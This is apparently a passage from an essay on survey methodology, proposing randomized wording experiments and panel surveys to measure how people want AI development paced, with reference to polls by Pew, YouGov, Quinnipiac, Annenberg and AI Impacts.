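Only a direct test can show how much wording affects answers about the pace of AI. Researchers could run one by randomly giving people different versions of the same question. The effect of wording varies widely between questions. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts gave some researchers a slightly longer definition of safety research than others, and the two groups gave safety research almost exactly the same priority. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an earlier study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked.

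One part of the experiment would ask whether companies should spend the coming year without training stronger models. Each person would read one of four descriptions:

- Companies are training stronger models, and will go on unless legislators order a pause.
- Companies are training stronger models, but a pause begins in January unless legislators cancel it.
- Companies have already paused for a year, and the pause ends in January unless legislators renew it.
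- Companies have already paused for a year, and the pause continues unless legislators end it.

If the pause goes ahead, the coming year is the same in all four versions. Omission bias would raise support for the pause in the second and fourth versions, where it requires no action. Status quo bias would raise support in the third and fourth, where a pause is already in place. With 4,000 respondents divided equally among the versions, each comparison would have a margin of error of about 3 points.

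People may also take a default as advice, assuming that whoever chose it had good reasons. A year-long pause may seem safer because nothing terrible has happened during it. The researchers should therefore tell all respondents that legislators chose the default at random and that the pause revealed nothing new about the risks.

Another part would state the deaths on both sides. Half the respondents would read that a pause leads to 60,000 deaths among patients waiting for treatment and prevents 40,000 deaths in AI accidents. The other half would read the question with the numbers swapped. People who want only to minimise deaths would reject the first pause and accept the second. Those who accept the first give more weight to deaths caused by AI, and those who reject the second give more weight to deaths caused by the pause. Either pattern could come from omission bias or from a sincere belief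 in the doctrine of doing and allowing, depending on whether a person sees the company or the legislature as the one acting.

Another group would read no numbers. If that group supported the second pause much more than people who had seen its death toll, many supporters had probably not been thinking about patients. If both groups supported it about equally, supporters had either already counted those deaths or did not care about them.

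### Asking the same people again

Repeated polls could show whether the pace people want shifts as the actual pace changes, but existing series give only hints. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 52% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share had been 38% in December 2022 and 52% in the summer of 2023, so it rose sharply within eight months and then stayed level for three years while AI became far more capable. People may have grown used to each new stage, or they may have thought that the benefits were growing as fast as the dangers. The question was also about the use of AI, not how fast its capabilities should advance.

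In YouGov polls, 71% of Americans said in early May 2026 that AI was advancing too fast, and 63% said so in late July. If AI was accelerating, as Amodei believes, a public with a fixed idea of the best pace should have become more critical. But YouGov describes the May question only as similar, and people may not have noticed an acceleration. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March poll in which a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, so many people had noticed its speed by then.

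Re-interviewing the same people would be more informative than comparing separate samples. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this in summer 2026 with 1,241 members of its spring panel. Opposition to new data centres near respondents' homes had risen from 49% to 61%, so views about AI can change quickly, but Annenberg did not ask what pace of AI development they preferred.

A panel survey on pace should ask people how fast they think AI is advancing, how fast they would like it to advance, and how large they think the risks and benefits are. It should describe the speeds in fixed terms, such as the improvement between two named models, because "the current pace" means something different each year.

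| What drives the preference | Four versions of the default | Death tolls exchanged | Panel, if AI speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission bias | More support when the pause needs no act | Many keep the same answer whichever toll is higher | No clear prediction |
| Status quo bias | More support when the pause already exists | No clear prediction | People who said "about right" say it again |
| Estimates of risks and benefits | Equal support in all four | Most choose the lower toll | People who said "about right" now say "too fast", unless they think safety has improved too |

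The panel would have to be large. If a quarter of 1,241 people first said the pace was about right, the researchers could follow only about 310 people, and the margin of error would be about 7 points after weighting like Annenberg's. Some of them would also change their answers for no particular reason. The correlation between people's answers in Annenberg's two waves ranged from 0.55 to 0.66, where 1 would mean perfectly stable answers.

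AI Impacts may be able to run a simpler check on its existing data, since it asked researchers about both their preferred pace and the chance of extinction. If researchers who put the chance at 1% wanted slower progress as often as those who put it at 25%, the risk of extinction could hardly explain the preference. A strong link between the two answers would be harder to interpret, because a dislike of fast change could also lead someone to overestimate the risk.
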